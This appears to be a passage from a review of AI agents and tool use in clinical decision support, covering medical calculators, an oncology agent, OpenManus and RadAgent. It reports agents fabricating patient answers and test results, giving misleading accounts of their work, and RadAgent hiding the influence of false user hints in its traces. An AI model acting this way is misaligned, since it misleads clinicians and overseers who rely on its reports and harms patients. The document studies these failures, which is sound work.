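A unit error is easier to catch. Many laboratories would report his creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL as 124 µmol/L. If the model passes on 124 as mg/dL, the result is 0.28 mL/min. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists both confused units and an out-of-date creatinine among the typical errors of language models. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a calculation system that checks units and plausibility and sends inconsistent inputs back to be extracted again. Such a check should stop the 124, but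 0.9 is an ordinary creatinine value and would pass unless the system also checked the date of the measurement.

Zhong and colleagues also report an error in extracting values for the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event in people with chest pain. The patient was a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure who took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. But the small model doing the extraction recorded that he did not have high cholesterol.

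| Item | Patient | Reference points | Points with the model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | 0 | 0 |
| ECG | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 47 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk factors | Three, or two without high cholesterol | 2 | 1 |
| Troponin (a marker of heart damage) | More than three times the upper limit | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | 4 |

This error would probably have done no harm, because scores from 4 to 6 all count as moderate risk. In a patient whose true score was 4, the same error would give 3, which counts as low risk, and doctors often consider sending such patients home. The reference answer is also debatable. Doctors prescribe statins to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal, so the drug alone does not establish the third risk factor. Somebody has to decide whether that factor is present before the calculator can run.

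The model extracted 97.5% of values correctly, but the whole system answered only 86.7% of the 1,100 cases correctly. A calculator in this benchmark needs six values on average, so if errors were independent, about 14% of cases would contain at least one wrong value (1 − 0.975⁶). Zhong and colleagues traced 80 wrong answers, or 7% of cases, to extraction. That is lower than 14%, probably because errors cluster in difficult notes and some wrong values don't change the answer. The other 66 wrong answers came from the calculators, which another language model had written.

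### Longer tasks with patient records

Doctors seldom tell an AI assistant which calculator to use, so it usually has to choose one itself. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, tested this ability with multiple-choice questions. On a subset of 100 questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly 66.0% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%.

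In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice together with the search for data. They gave 23 models 118 tasks, each phrased loosely, as a doctor might ask, and requiring several calculators. The models had to get the patient's values by querying a hospital-style database through the Model Context Protocol. The table shows three leading models of late 2025 and CalcMate-30B, a smaller model the team trained to use tools.

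| Model | Required calculators chosen | Required data retrieved | Results correct | Python calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% | 3.93 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 55.5% | 26.5% | 0.65 |
| CalcMate-30B | 65.7% | 75.3% | 20.1% | 8.21 |

These models had no ready-made calculators. They could search the web for a formula and run Python code, but most relied on memory and seldom did either. A library like OpenMedCalc would therefore probably raise the share of correct results, but not beyond the share of calculators that the model chooses, which was two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. More tool use was not enough either. CalcMate-30B retrieved more of the required data than any other model in the table but had the fewest correct results.

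In one task, the patient was a 58-year-old man with pneumonia who was developing respiratory failure. GPT-5 got two of the ten required results right. It computed correctly that his lungs were transferring oxygen very poorly, but reported that it could not find his blood oxygen saturation, although the database held a value of 91%. It skipped four calculators, and it calculated the volume of each breath when the task required the correct depth for a breathing tube. Zhu and colleagues still judged its written advice clinically appropriate, so a doctor could not have told from the quality of the advice that eight of the ten results were missing or wrong.

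### When a model writes the calculators

Hand-written libraries are small because someone has to program and test every calculator. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models do this work. GPT-3.5 screened about 340,000 article records from PubMed, a database of medical literature. GPT-4 then drafted 24,190 calculators from the abstracts and checked its own drafts against six criteria. The 2,164 that passed form a library called RiskCalcs.

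Three human annotators examined 100 of these calculators, half of them from the most cited articles, and found the computing logic correct in 87.6%. If that rate held for the whole library, about 270 calculators would have faulty logic. The team also ran unit tests, which compare a program's output with a known answer. The calculators passed 91.6% of 500 tests with inputs generated by GPT-4, and 84.0% of 100 harder tests that people wrote to include values close to a decision boundary. The lower figure matters more for patients near a treatment threshold.

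AgentMD, the agent that uses this library, answered 87.7% of 350 exam-style questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. But the team built the questions only from calculators whose logic and interpretation the annotators had found correct. The 87.7% therefore measures how well the agent chooses and uses sound calculators, not the harm from faulty ones.

AgentMD performed worse on emergency department notes. Physicians chose 16 common calculators, and for each one, two of the physicians reviewed the five patients whom AgentMD ranked at highest risk. Among patients who were at least partly eligible for the calculator, they rated 52.3% of the calculations correct and 28.5% partly correct. The HEART score had one of the two worst results because AgentMD made incorrect assumptions about missing values. The team had sensibly designed AgentMD to report a range from the best case to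 the worst when values were missing, but it evidently didn't always do so.

Newer models write better calculators. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for 55 calculators, wrote the programs and repaired them after trial runs on eight examples each. With correct inputs, the programs gave the right answer in 94.9% of cases, compared with 74.5% without the lookup and repair.

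Eight examples may not expose a faulty branch in a program. One program had to convert a dose of hydrocortisone, a steroid, into the equivalent dose of dexamethasone. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found a match inside the longer word and used the wrong conversion factor. It returned 4.89 mg instead of the reference answer of 6.029 mg. Every patient on hydrocortisone would get the same error, and the output would look as precise as a correct one.

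People make such mistakes too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in MedCalc-Bench's own calculators, including a misspelt variable name that meant patients with liver disease never got the points for it. Another error was premature rounding in the steroid calculator, which probably explains the reference answer of 6.029 mg. The usual equivalence, 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, gives 6.11 mg, but rounding the factor from 0.0375 to 0.037 gives 6.029 mg. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, concluded that at least 27% of the original benchmark's test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. A calculator without bugs can still be out of date. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues raised concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16 of the 55 formulas, and current guidelines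 had already replaced four of them.

### What does not carry over to perception

Correcting the misspelt variable removes that error for every later patient. The published formula defines the correct output, so a tester can check each branch and boundary against it, and a simple calculator can come close to being verified in the strict sense. The maker of a nodule detector can lower its error rate by retraining it, but even after the best validation, the detector will still miss some nodules and mark some spots that are not nodules.

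When a calculator is correct and has the right inputs, the general model should always copy the result. With a detector, the model has to judge when to disagree, because copying every result would also copy the detector's false marks. The calculator experiments barely tested that judgement. None of them used deliberately corrupted tool output, though other researchers have done this with code executors.

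Calculator errors are also easier to find afterwards. In the HEART case, the trace would show "hypercholesterolemia: false" beside the score, and a doctor who knew about the atorvastatin could question the entry and redo the sum in a minute. A detector's record of an 8 mm nodule with a score of 0.81 contains nothing to recalculate, so the doctor has to look at the scan again.

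## An oncology agent with pathology and radiology tools

To choose a treatment for advanced cancer, a doctor has to know whether the tumours are growing, which mutations they carry and which drugs the guidelines recommend. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) built an agent that gets these answers from separate tools. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 coordinates the tools.

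| Tool | What GPT-4 sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Three slide classifiers | A patient identifier and the markers to test | A yes-or-no prediction for each marker, with a probability |
| MedSAM | A scan image and a box around a tumour | The tumour's outline, and from that its area |
| GPT-4V, a vision-language model | One or more scan images | A written radiology report |
| Calculator | Numbers | A sum, difference, product or ratio |
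| OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations | A gene and its alteration | Matching drugs, with the strength of the evidence |
| Google and PubMed | Search terms | Web pages and medical articles |

The classifiers use microscope slides of tumour tissue to predict results that normally require a molecular test. Two predict mutations in the genes KRAS and BRAF. The third predicts microsatellite instability, a pattern of DNA errors that makes immunotherapy more likely to work.

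GPT-4 decides which tools to call and in what order. Retrieval then runs in every case. GPT-4 splits the doctor's question into as many as 12 smaller ones, and a program searches about 6,800 guidelines and other medical documents for the ten passages most relevant to each. GPT-4 then writes an answer with citations.

### One patient, from two scans to a recommendation

The team wrote its own patient cases. It published an earlier version of the study, with 11 cases, as a 2024 preprint, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agents for Clinical Decision Making in Oncology*. The preprint's appendix reproduces the tool results, so readers can follow each case step by step.

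One of the fictional patients is Ms Xing, who is 33 and has bile duct cancer. After surgery, an MRI scan in September 2023 showed a single new tumour in her liver. She had a second scan in February 2024, and her doctor asks whether the tumour has grown and which treatments remain.

The case text gives the tumour's pixel coordinates on both scans, so GPT-4 doesn't have to find it. GPT-4 copies the coordinates into two calls to MedSAM, which returns areas of 133 and 518, and uses the calculator to divide 518 by 133, which gives 3.89. It then looks up two mutations from Ms Xing's laboratory report in OncoKB, searches Google and PubMed, and runs the slide classifiers. It reports that the disease has progressed and suggests dabrafenib with trametinib, two drugs that target her BRAF mutation, along with several alternatives.

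GPT-4 also flagged a contradiction between the laboratory report, which listed microsatellite instability, and the classifier, which predicted a stable tumour with a probability of 0.89. It asked for clarification and recommended immunotherapy only if the instability was confirmed. A system that copied the classifier's output would not have given this sensible advice.

The growth ratio is less reliable than it appears. The boxes in the case text grew from 375 to 2,500 square pixels, a factor of 6.7, while the area MedSAM outlined grew by a factor of 3.9. Either the boxes fit loosely or MedSAM's outlines are inaccurate. Both ratios show growth, so the advice to Ms Xing would probably be the same.

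For another patient, Mrs Williams, the case text gives the same box for both scans, so the measured change depends on MedSAM's outlines, which had areas of 204 and 367. GPT-4 wrote that the ratio of 1.8 "clearly indicates progressive disease" and advised a change of drugs. RECIST, the standard oncologists use to judge tumour response, compares diameters instead of areas, and for progression it requires growth of at least 20% and at least 5 mm. If the tumour kept its shape, its diameter grew by about 34% (√1.8 = 1.34). The case text puts the tumour at about 5 mm, so that is less than 2 mm of growth. By that standard, the measurement alone does not show progression. The division was correct, but GPT-4 misinterpreted the result.

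### Probabilities close to one half

The KRAS result determines whether a patient with colorectal cancer should get an anti-EGFR drug, such as panitumumab or cetuximab. These drugs block a growth signal, but they do not work if the tumour has a KRAS mutation. The classifier gives the probability of a mutation and appears to switch from "no" to "yes" at 0.5.

For Mrs Adams the probability of a KRAS mutation was 0.48, and GPT-4 wrote that she had none and was a candidate for anti-EGFR treatment. For Mrs Smith it was 0.52, and GPT-4 advised stopping her panitumumab. An earlier laboratory test had found no mutation in her tumour, and GPT-4 took the difference as a sign that the cancer had become resistant. That is possible, because tumours do acquire KRAS mutations during such treatment. But GPT-4 asked for further testing only to identify the subtype of the mutation, as if the mutation were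 certain. A third patient, Mr Doe, also had a probability of 0.52, but in his case GPT-4 wrote of a "slight likelihood".

The classifiers were right in all seven of the preprint's cases with slides, so GPT-4 may have reached the right conclusion about Mrs Smith. But a doctor who read only the recommendation would not realise that it was based on a result close to a coin toss, although GPT-4 printed the 0.52 elsewhere in its answer.

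GPT-4 also misstated what some probabilities meant. Its summary for Mrs Adams describes her BRAF gene as "wild-type with a very low probability of 0.03". Wild-type means unmutated, so the literal meaning is that she almost certainly has a mutation, but the classifier's result was that she almost certainly does not. A program that checked only whether the 0.03 had been copied correctly would have missed the error.

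### Results on 20 cases

For the 2025 article, Ferber and colleagues expanded the set to 20 cases, mostly cancers of the digestive system. Four clinicians with expertise in oncology rated the answers. Each answer received the majority's rating, or the worse rating if there was a tie.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Required tool uses that GPT-4 made | 56 of 64 | 87.5% |
| Correct statements | 223 of 245 | 91.0% |
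| Wrong statements | 16 of 245 | 6.5% |
| Potentially harmful statements | 6 of 245 | 2.4% |
| Citations that support the statement | 194 of 257 | 75.5% |
| Questions and instructions dealt with | 63 of 67 | 94.0% |
| Expected answers covered | 95 of 109 | 87.2% |

GPT-4 missed eight required tool uses, but every required call it made ran successfully. In the preprint it had missed only one of 33, so the results from that smaller set were too favourable. The count also includes tools that the doctor's question explicitly told GPT-4 to use, and following such an instruction is easier than recognising that a tool is needed.

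An accuracy of 91% per statement is less reassuring when errors are counted per patient. The answers averaged about 12 statements each, and the 22 wrong or harmful statements come to slightly more than one per patient. The six harmful statements could all be in one patient's answer or spread across six.

The ratings may also be somewhat generous. GPT-4 called Mrs Adams a candidate for "continued" anti-EGFR treatment, and all four raters marked the statement correct. But the case text lists no anti-EGFR drug, and the bevacizumab she was taking has a different target.

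Citations should let a doctor check the answer quickly, which is part of the argument that modular systems are easier to inspect. However, about a quarter of the 257 citations did not support the statement they followed. Of these, 59 were unrelated to the statement and four contradicted it.

The agent's performance depended heavily on the choice of general model. When the team gave the same tools to two open models, Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required calls and Mixtral 8x7B completed 7.8%. Llama-3 sometimes invented tumour locations and submitted them for image analysis. MedSAM has to be given a location to analyse, so even a perfectly accurate version could not have prevented this error.

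The team ran each case only once, and when GPT-4 refused to answer a medical question, they restarted until it did. Ferber and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and name the small sample as its main limitation. Fictional patients are common in this field, and the review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) notes that most evaluations of treatment-planning agents still use simulated or retrospective data.

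### What the rise from 30.3% to 87.2% measures

In the study's best-known result, the agent covered 87.2% of the expected answers, compared with 30.3% (33 of 109) for GPT-4 alone. This is a measure of completeness, although the abstract's term for it is "decision-making accuracy". The experts listed the treatments and findings a good answer should mention, and the raters counted how many appeared.

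The agent had perception tools, web and database searches, and guideline passages, all of which GPT-4 alone lacked. The team added all three at once, so nobody can tell how much of the 57-point gain came from the narrow tools. Testing GPT-4 with the guidelines but no tools, and again with the tools but no guidelines, would have helped separate the effects.

GPT-4 alone also could not open the scans or slides, so when a doctor asked whether a tumour had grown, it could only guess or answer that it lacked the information. Part of the gain therefore comes from giving the model access to the patient's data. A radiologist's written report, or a vision-language model that took the scans as input, might have had much the same effect as MedSAM.

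Other writers have drawn more from the comparison than it can support. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025), a review, cites the rise to 87.2% in support of routing work to specialised models and says that this approach preserves their precision. TU Dresden (2025), where several of the researchers work, announced that the tools and retrieval had "significantly reduced" hallucinations. The researchers compared GPT-4 alone with the agent only on completeness and did not count the false statements GPT-4 made alone, so the study did not measure a reduction. A reduction is plausible, since GPT-4 alone wrongly reported progression in some cases where the agent did not.

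### Tools that nobody had validated for this use

Few of the agent's perception tools counted as validated in this study. The team had no reference outlines for MedSAM and judged it by whether the agent reached the right conclusion about the disease. Doctors care about that outcome, but this test can hide errors in the outlines. If an outline were 40% too large on both scans, the growth ratio would still be correct, but the outline would be wrong for any decision that depends on the tumour's actual size.

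The team trained and tested the slide classifiers on images from the same public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, so good results there may not carry over to another hospital's slides. The KRAS and BRAF classifiers were also trained on colorectal tissue, but Ms Xing has bile duct cancer. GPT-4 sent only her identifier and the marker names in its call, so the classifiers could not reject the request as outside their population.

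The agent received one image per scan. For the hospital's own scans, an experienced radiologist had chosen that image. A real CT scan can contain hundreds of images, and finding the one with the tumour is a large part of the work of reading it.

GPT-4V is the most awkward component because it is itself a general model. In the preprint, it read the scans in eight of the 11 cases, and MedSAM handled the other three. So for most of these patients, a general model was both the radiology tool and the orchestrator. According to the case text, one of them, Mr Lee, had a small lung nodule on a CT scan from November 2023. GPT-4V described that scan as free of obvious abnormalities. It then found more and denser opacities on the later scan, and GPT-4 reported that the nodules had progressed. The conclusion may be right, but there was no proper basis for a comparison because GPT-4V had not reported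 the first nodule.

The team used a free version of the OncoKB database that covered only three genes, so the search returned no drugs for Mrs Williams' microsatellite instability. GPT-4 still suggested immunotherapy because it had other sources. A system that treated the empty result as "no treatment exists" would have withheld a useful option.

Ferber and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations, but reply that their study was about how well a language model uses tools, and that a hospital would replace these tools with better-validated ones. Their example is MSIntuit, a clinical-grade product that screens colorectal cancer slides for microsatellite instability. This is an advantage of the design, since a hospital can replace one classifier without retraining GPT-4.

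But a better classifier would not correct how GPT-4 handles a probability of 0.52, or stop it from sending a bile duct slide to a colorectal tool. The new classifier would also have its own threshold and output format, so somebody would have to retest the whole combination.

### A larger test of clinical agents

Some of the same researchers later ran a broader test with less encouraging results. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model Llama-4 with OpenManus, an existing open-source agent system that the team ran on Llama-4 and adapted with medical prompts. The agent could search the web, run code and edit files, and the team added a medical-vision tool for cases with images.

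Some of the cases came from *AgentClinic*, a simulation in which a model has to question a patient and request test results before it makes a diagnosis. This is much harder than answering exam questions that supply all the facts, and accuracy can drop to less than a tenth of what it is on those questions.

The table shows the most accurate version of OpenManus in each test. Tokens are the word fragments a model processes, and they largely determine the cost.

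| Test | Llama-4 alone | OpenManus | Tokens per case, alone | Tokens per case, OpenManus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations based on exam questions | 51.4% | 60.3% | 14,576 | 168,957 |
| Consultations based on hospital records | 21.0% | 28.0% | 14,885 | 184,227 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 276 | 29,150 |
| Consultations with images shown at the start | 25.0% | 27.5% | 25,136 | 206,124 |
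| Consultations with images on request | 30.0% | 29.2% | 17,055 | 209,535 |

Only the gain on the multiple-choice questions was statistically significant. The agent used about 8 to 106 times as many tokens as Llama-4, and more than 10 times as many in most tests.

These results provide little evidence about validated perception tools, because most of the calls were web searches. The vision tool is the closest equivalent, and it produced no clear benefit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the image tool and competition between the tools. The models are also well behind today's best, so the accuracy figures are out of date, though the method of counting fabrications is still useful.

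The team read the agent's reasoning in the consultations and counted two kinds of fabrication. In one, the agent asked the patient a question and then made up the reply. In the other, it made up a test result without requesting the real one. A filter, also based on Llama-4, was meant to remove these fabrications before they influenced the conversation.

| Version of OpenManus | Fabrications | Blocked | Consultations still affected |
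|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions: original | 728 | 532 (73%) | 69.6% |
| Exam questions: medical prompt | 512 | 399 (78%) | 43.5% |
| Exam questions: medical prompt, more tool use | 461 | 367 (80%) | 36.0% |
| Hospital records: original | 788 | 574 (73%) | 69.0% |
| Hospital records: medical prompt | 520 | 440 (85%) | 30.0% |
| Hospital records: medical prompt, more tool use | 525 | 447 (85%) | 33.5% |

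The filter never blocked more than 85% of the agent's hallucinations. According to the abstract, the agent's safeguards filtered out 89.9%, but that figure compares the hallucinations left in the last version with all those the original version produced, so it combines the effect of the filter with that of the new prompts.

Diagnoses were about as accurate in the affected consultations as in the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fabrication may have led the agent to gather more information, which would have helped by accident. They did not test this explanation.

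Most of the reduction in fabrications came with the medical prompt, which included examples meant to discourage them. Encouraging the agent to use tools raised the number of web searches on the exam cases from 499 to 2,049. Fabrications fell by another 51 on those cases but rose by five on the hospital records. The invented test results are the most relevant to the argument for narrow tools, because the agent could have requested real values from the simulated record but sometimes made them up instead.

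## An agent that reads chest CT scans through ten tools

The general models in the oncology agent and in OpenManus had no training with the particular tools they were given. Reinforcement learning can provide that training. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In April 2026, Roschewitz and colleagues described RadAgent, an agent they built with this method to write reports on chest CT scans. Its orchestrator is a 14-billion-parameter version of the open language model Qwen3. This model reads only text, so all its information about a scan comes from its tools.

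### From a draft to a report

RadAgent first calls CT-Chat, a vision-language model for chest CT, which drafts a report on the whole scan. The orchestrator then works through a nine-part checklist covering the airways, the lungs, the lining around the lungs, the heart, the large vessels and central chest, the diaphragm and upper abdomen, the bones, the chest wall, and devices such as catheters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the checklist, and a radiologist corrected it.

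For each item, the orchestrator chooses a tool and, if the tool accepts one, a question. After reading the result, it rewrites a scratchpad, a running list of findings. Its instructions state that tools make mistakes and that it should settle contradictions by calling more tools and following the majority. When it has enough information, it writes the report from only the last version of the scratchpad. A finding dropped along the way is therefore missing from the report, although it remains in the trace.

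| Tool | What it returns | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Report drafting | A draft report | CT-Chat |
| Questions about the scan | A short answer | CT-Chat |
| Questions about slices | A short answer | Gemma 3, a general vision-language model |
| Disease classifier | Probabilities for 18 findings | CT-CLIP |
| Organ outlines | The position of organs such as the heart | TotalSegmentator |
| Fluid outlines | Fluid around the lungs or heart | TotalSegmentator |
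| Three slice selectors | Single images from the scan | Ordinary code |
| Windowing | The scan with adjusted contrast | Ordinary code |

Only the classifier and the two outlining tools are narrow perception tools. After training, RadAgent mostly used the draft, the classifier and repeated questions to CT-Chat. In practice, CT-Chat, a vision-language model, answers questions about its own draft, and the classifier provides a second assessment.

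That second opinion isn't very independent. CT-Chat uses CT-CLIP's image encoder, and both models were trained on CT-RATE, a collection of 25,692 chest scans with reports (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2026, *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*). They may therefore make the same mistakes, which weakens the majority rule.

Neither model is ready for clinical use. Hamamci and colleagues write that their classifiers still fall short of the level needed in hospitals. Three radiologists who rated 150 of CT-Chat's reports gave them average scores of 3.4, 4.1 and 4.5 out of 10. The same study provides some support for narrow tools, because CT-Chat's reports became significantly more accurate when the team also gave it each nodule's position, diameter and volume, measured by a dedicated algorithm.

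### Two published traces

Roschewitz and colleagues published two traces as examples of RadAgent working well. In one, CT-Chat's draft mentioned tiny nodules in both lungs, but the classifier returned "negative" for nodules, with a probability of 0.43. RadAgent kept the nodules in its final report. That may be correct, since a classifier can easily miss nodules this small, but the published reasoning never mentions the disagreement.

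The same report ends by stating that "devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present", which is the wording of the checklist item. CT-Chat had apparently confirmed that there were devices, and the orchestrator turned the list of examples into a finding, so a doctor can't tell whether the patient has a pacemaker.

In the other trace, CT-Chat responded to the question about devices by requesting the scan, which it already had. This may be a false refusal like those TIDE caused, because CT-Chat's developers had added an instruction to stop it from inventing findings when no scan is supplied. The orchestrator then extracted five slices and put the question to Gemma, which reported several catheters, a surgical clip and a possible pacemaker lead, all of which went into the report.

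The paper presents this as successful recovery from an error, but Gemma's answer is doubtful. It placed the surgical clip on the third, fourth and fifth of the selected slices. The slice numbers suggest a scan of about 300 slices, and a chest scan covers roughly 30 cm, so the selected slices are about 5 cm apart. A single clip visible on three of them would be about 10 cm long, but surgical clips are usually about a centimetre or less. Gemma may have seen several clips, or it may have made one up. A reader who checks the slice numbers in the trace can at least spot the problem.

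### What the reward contains

In training, the orchestrator made eight attempts at each scan. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for that scan and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The reward changed after step 90 of 150.

| Part of the reward | What it measures | Weight, first 90 steps | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report quality | Agreement with the radiologist's report, as the sum of two scores | 1 | 1 |
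| Diversity | Share of the ten tools used at least once | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Coherence | Share of calls whose output helps the report or a later call | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Success | Share of calls that run without an error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tool sequence | A language model's ratings of checklist use and of the order of calls, as the sum of two scores | 0 | 0.2 |

Report quality can contribute up to 2 points of a possible 2.9 in the later phase, and the tool-sequence term up to 0.4.

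When the team left out the tool-sequence term, RadAgent stopped following the checklist and its tool calls became less coherent. When they included the term from the start, RadAgent followed the checklist but wrote worse reports, because the term penalised early experiments with unusual sequences. As a compromise, the team added the term after 90 steps.

Rewarding good reports was therefore not enough to produce an orderly examination. The trace is orderly partly because the agent was also rewarded for steps that looked orderly to another language model. An orderly trace is still easier to inspect than a chaotic one, but its neatness is poor evidence that the listed steps determined the report.

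Training also fits the orchestrator to its particular tools, so the team expects to retrain it whenever those tools change substantially. They suggest that a hospital could turn the learned sequence of tool calls into a fixed workflow, which would be easier to validate and could need less hardware than the current eight graphics processors.

### How large the accuracy gain is

The main test asks whether a report mentions 18 common findings, such as emphysema or fluid around the lungs. For each finding, the F1 score is

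F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of scans in which the system correctly reports the finding, FP is the number in which it falsely reports the finding, and FN is the number in which it misses the finding. Macro-F1 is the average of the 18 scores, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 applies the formula once to the total counts for all 18 findings, so common findings affect the score more.

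An invented example with two conditions shows how macro-F1 and micro-F1 differ. Suppose a system finds 200 of 400 cases of a common condition, with 200 false reports, and none of 20 cases of a rare one. Its F1 scores for the two conditions are 0.5 and 0, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.25 and a micro-F1 of 0.49. If an improved version also finds 10 of the 20 rare cases, with 10 false reports, macro-F1 doubles to 0.5 while micro-F1 rises only to 0.50.

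On the CT-RATE test set, RadAgent's macro-F1 was 5.8 percentage points higher than CT-Chat's, and its micro-F1 was 5.1 points higher. Roschewitz and colleagues also report these gains as relative improvements of 35.4% and 18.6%, which look larger because CT-Chat's scores were so low.

| Measure | CT-Chat | RadAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 5.8 ÷ 0.354 = 16.4% | 22.2% |
| Micro-F1 | 5.1 ÷ 0.186 = 27.4% | 32.5% |

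A micro-F1 of 32.5% means about 4.2 missed or false findings for every correct one, compared with about 5.3 for CT-Chat. This is a real improvement, mostly on findings that CT-Chat often missed, but no radiologist could rely on either system.

The tools alone did not guarantee a gain. Before training, RadAgent had the same tools, instructions and checklist as the trained version, and it already beat CT-Chat on macro-F1. But on RadChestCT, a set of about 3,600 scans from another hospital system, its micro-F1 was significantly lower than CT-Chat's. It may have found more rare conditions while making more mistakes on common ones. Training reversed this result, so RadAgent beat CT-Chat on these scans too.

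The evaluation doesn't compare the agent with its best tool, the disease classifier, used alone. The classifier returns probabilities for the same 18 findings that the test counts, so a short script could turn its output into a report. Without a score for that script, we can't tell whether the orchestrator improves on the classifier's accuracy or reduces it.

Newer models that use no tools score much higher. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) lists a macro-F1 of 28.7% for CT-Chat and up to 44.8% for newer models. In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a score of 59.2% for reports from a single vision-language model. They warn that studies on CT-RATE differ in how they count scans, extract labels and average the scores, which probably explains why CT-Chat scores 16.4% in one paper and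 28.7% in another. Even so, the gap between 22.2% and 59.2% is so wide that a better image model, which RadAgent could use for its drafts, would probably help it more than better orchestration.

### Scores based on text labels

All these scores depend on a text classifier that extracts findings from the reports an AI system writes. Hamamci and colleagues trained it on 1,000 reports they had labelled by hand, then used it to label the rest of CT-RATE. Because the classifier produced the dataset's labels, it was bound to agree with them when run on the radiologists' reports. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* nevertheless concludes from the classifier's F1 of 0.982 on those reports that it is not a bottleneck.

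RadAgent's reward also includes this classifier's score, so some of the gain may come from learning to word findings in a way the classifier recognises, an advantage CT-Chat did not have. The 18 labels omit size, side and severity, so a report that puts a nodule in the wrong lung still receives full credit for the nodule.

Roschewitz and colleagues had good reason to avoid GREEN, a popular alternative score in which a language model compares all the findings in two reports. GREEN gave 0.88 to a report that copied the normal findings but denied a large collection of fluid around both lungs, and 0.22 to a short report that correctly mentioned the fluid.

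### The false-hint experiment

The team also tested whether a misleading remark could change a report. They took 1,000 scans from the test set and chose one finding for each. They ran each scan with a true hint added to the request, and again with a false one, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification" for a patient without any.

Of the findings each system judged correctly without a hint, RadAgent still judged 83.7% correctly after a false hint, and CT-Chat 58.9%. The remaining 16.3% and 41.1% are commission errors.

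Roschewitz and colleagues credit the tool results, which RadAgent can check the hint against. The separation of roles may also help. CT-Chat on its own receives the hint with the scan, whereas in RadAgent the hint goes to the orchestrator, which can send CT-Chat a neutral question. If that is the reason, keeping perception separate from conversation is an advantage even when the perception tool is itself a vision-language model.

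The team then measured faithfulness by taking the cases in which a hint, true or false, had changed the answer to match it, and checking whether the report or the trace acknowledged the hint. RadAgent did so in 37.0% of these cases and CT-Chat in none, partly because CT-Chat outputs only a report, with no trace.

RadAgent still did not disclose most of the answer changes that hints caused. The team had a second language model recheck up to 100 cases with an acknowledgement and 100 without, but there were only 61 with one. If those 61 were all of them, RadAgent changed its answer to match a hint about 165 times and did not disclose the hint's influence in about 104 of those cases. A doctor reading one of those 104 traces would see tool calls and reasons, but no sign that the user's hint had mattered. A trace can also fail to show that the agent revised its answer after a false tool result.

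The 37.0% figure is probably too high. The second model disagreed with 9% of the labels it rechecked, and the team treats the figure as an upper bound. The definition is also generous, because it accepts a sentence such as "You mentioned bronchiectasis, and that matches the scan", which mentions the hint but still presents the scan as the evidence. However, the orchestrator ran at a setting that makes its output vary from run to run, so some answers may have changed by chance, with no influence to disclose. Repeating the runs without a hint would have shown how many answers change by chance.

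Myronenko and colleagues are more cautious about their own model's written reasoning. They offer it as an explanation for a radiologist to review and do not assume that it shows how the model reached its answer.

### Learning which tool to trust

RadAgent's majority rule treats its tools as equally reliable. An orchestrator could instead learn from past cases which tool is better at each type of question. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained a chest X-ray agent to do this. Its two tools, MedGemma and Lingshu, are medical vision-language models that answer questions about an image. The orchestrator is a separate vision-language model. During training, it calls both tools and, if they disagree, follows one at random. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus small rewards for using the right format.

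On 618 multiple-choice questions, the agent answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu and 66.7% for MedGemma. Without the training, the same orchestrator scored 69.3% when it combined the two tools' answers, slightly less than Lingshu alone. In one example, it chose Lingshu's longer, more detailed answer, although MedGemma's short one was correct.

When the two tools disagreed and one of them was right, the trained agent chose the right one 63.8% of the time. The published percentages imply 174 such questions, of which the agent got 111 right. Always trusting Lingshu would have got 98 right, so the training gained 13 of the 76 questions it could have gained over that simple rule. A perfect choice between the two tools would have raised the overall score to 82.5%.

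In *Picking the Right Specialist*, Saha, Strong and colleagues (2026) use a larger set of tools, with 55 models for chest X-rays, including 17 disease detectors. They trained a separate selector, ToolSelect, to pick one model for each request. For every candidate model, ToolSelect uses 16 to 64 past cases, with the correct answers and the candidate's answers. It gives most weight to the cases that resemble the current one, so it can choose a model that is mediocre on average but good at this type of image.

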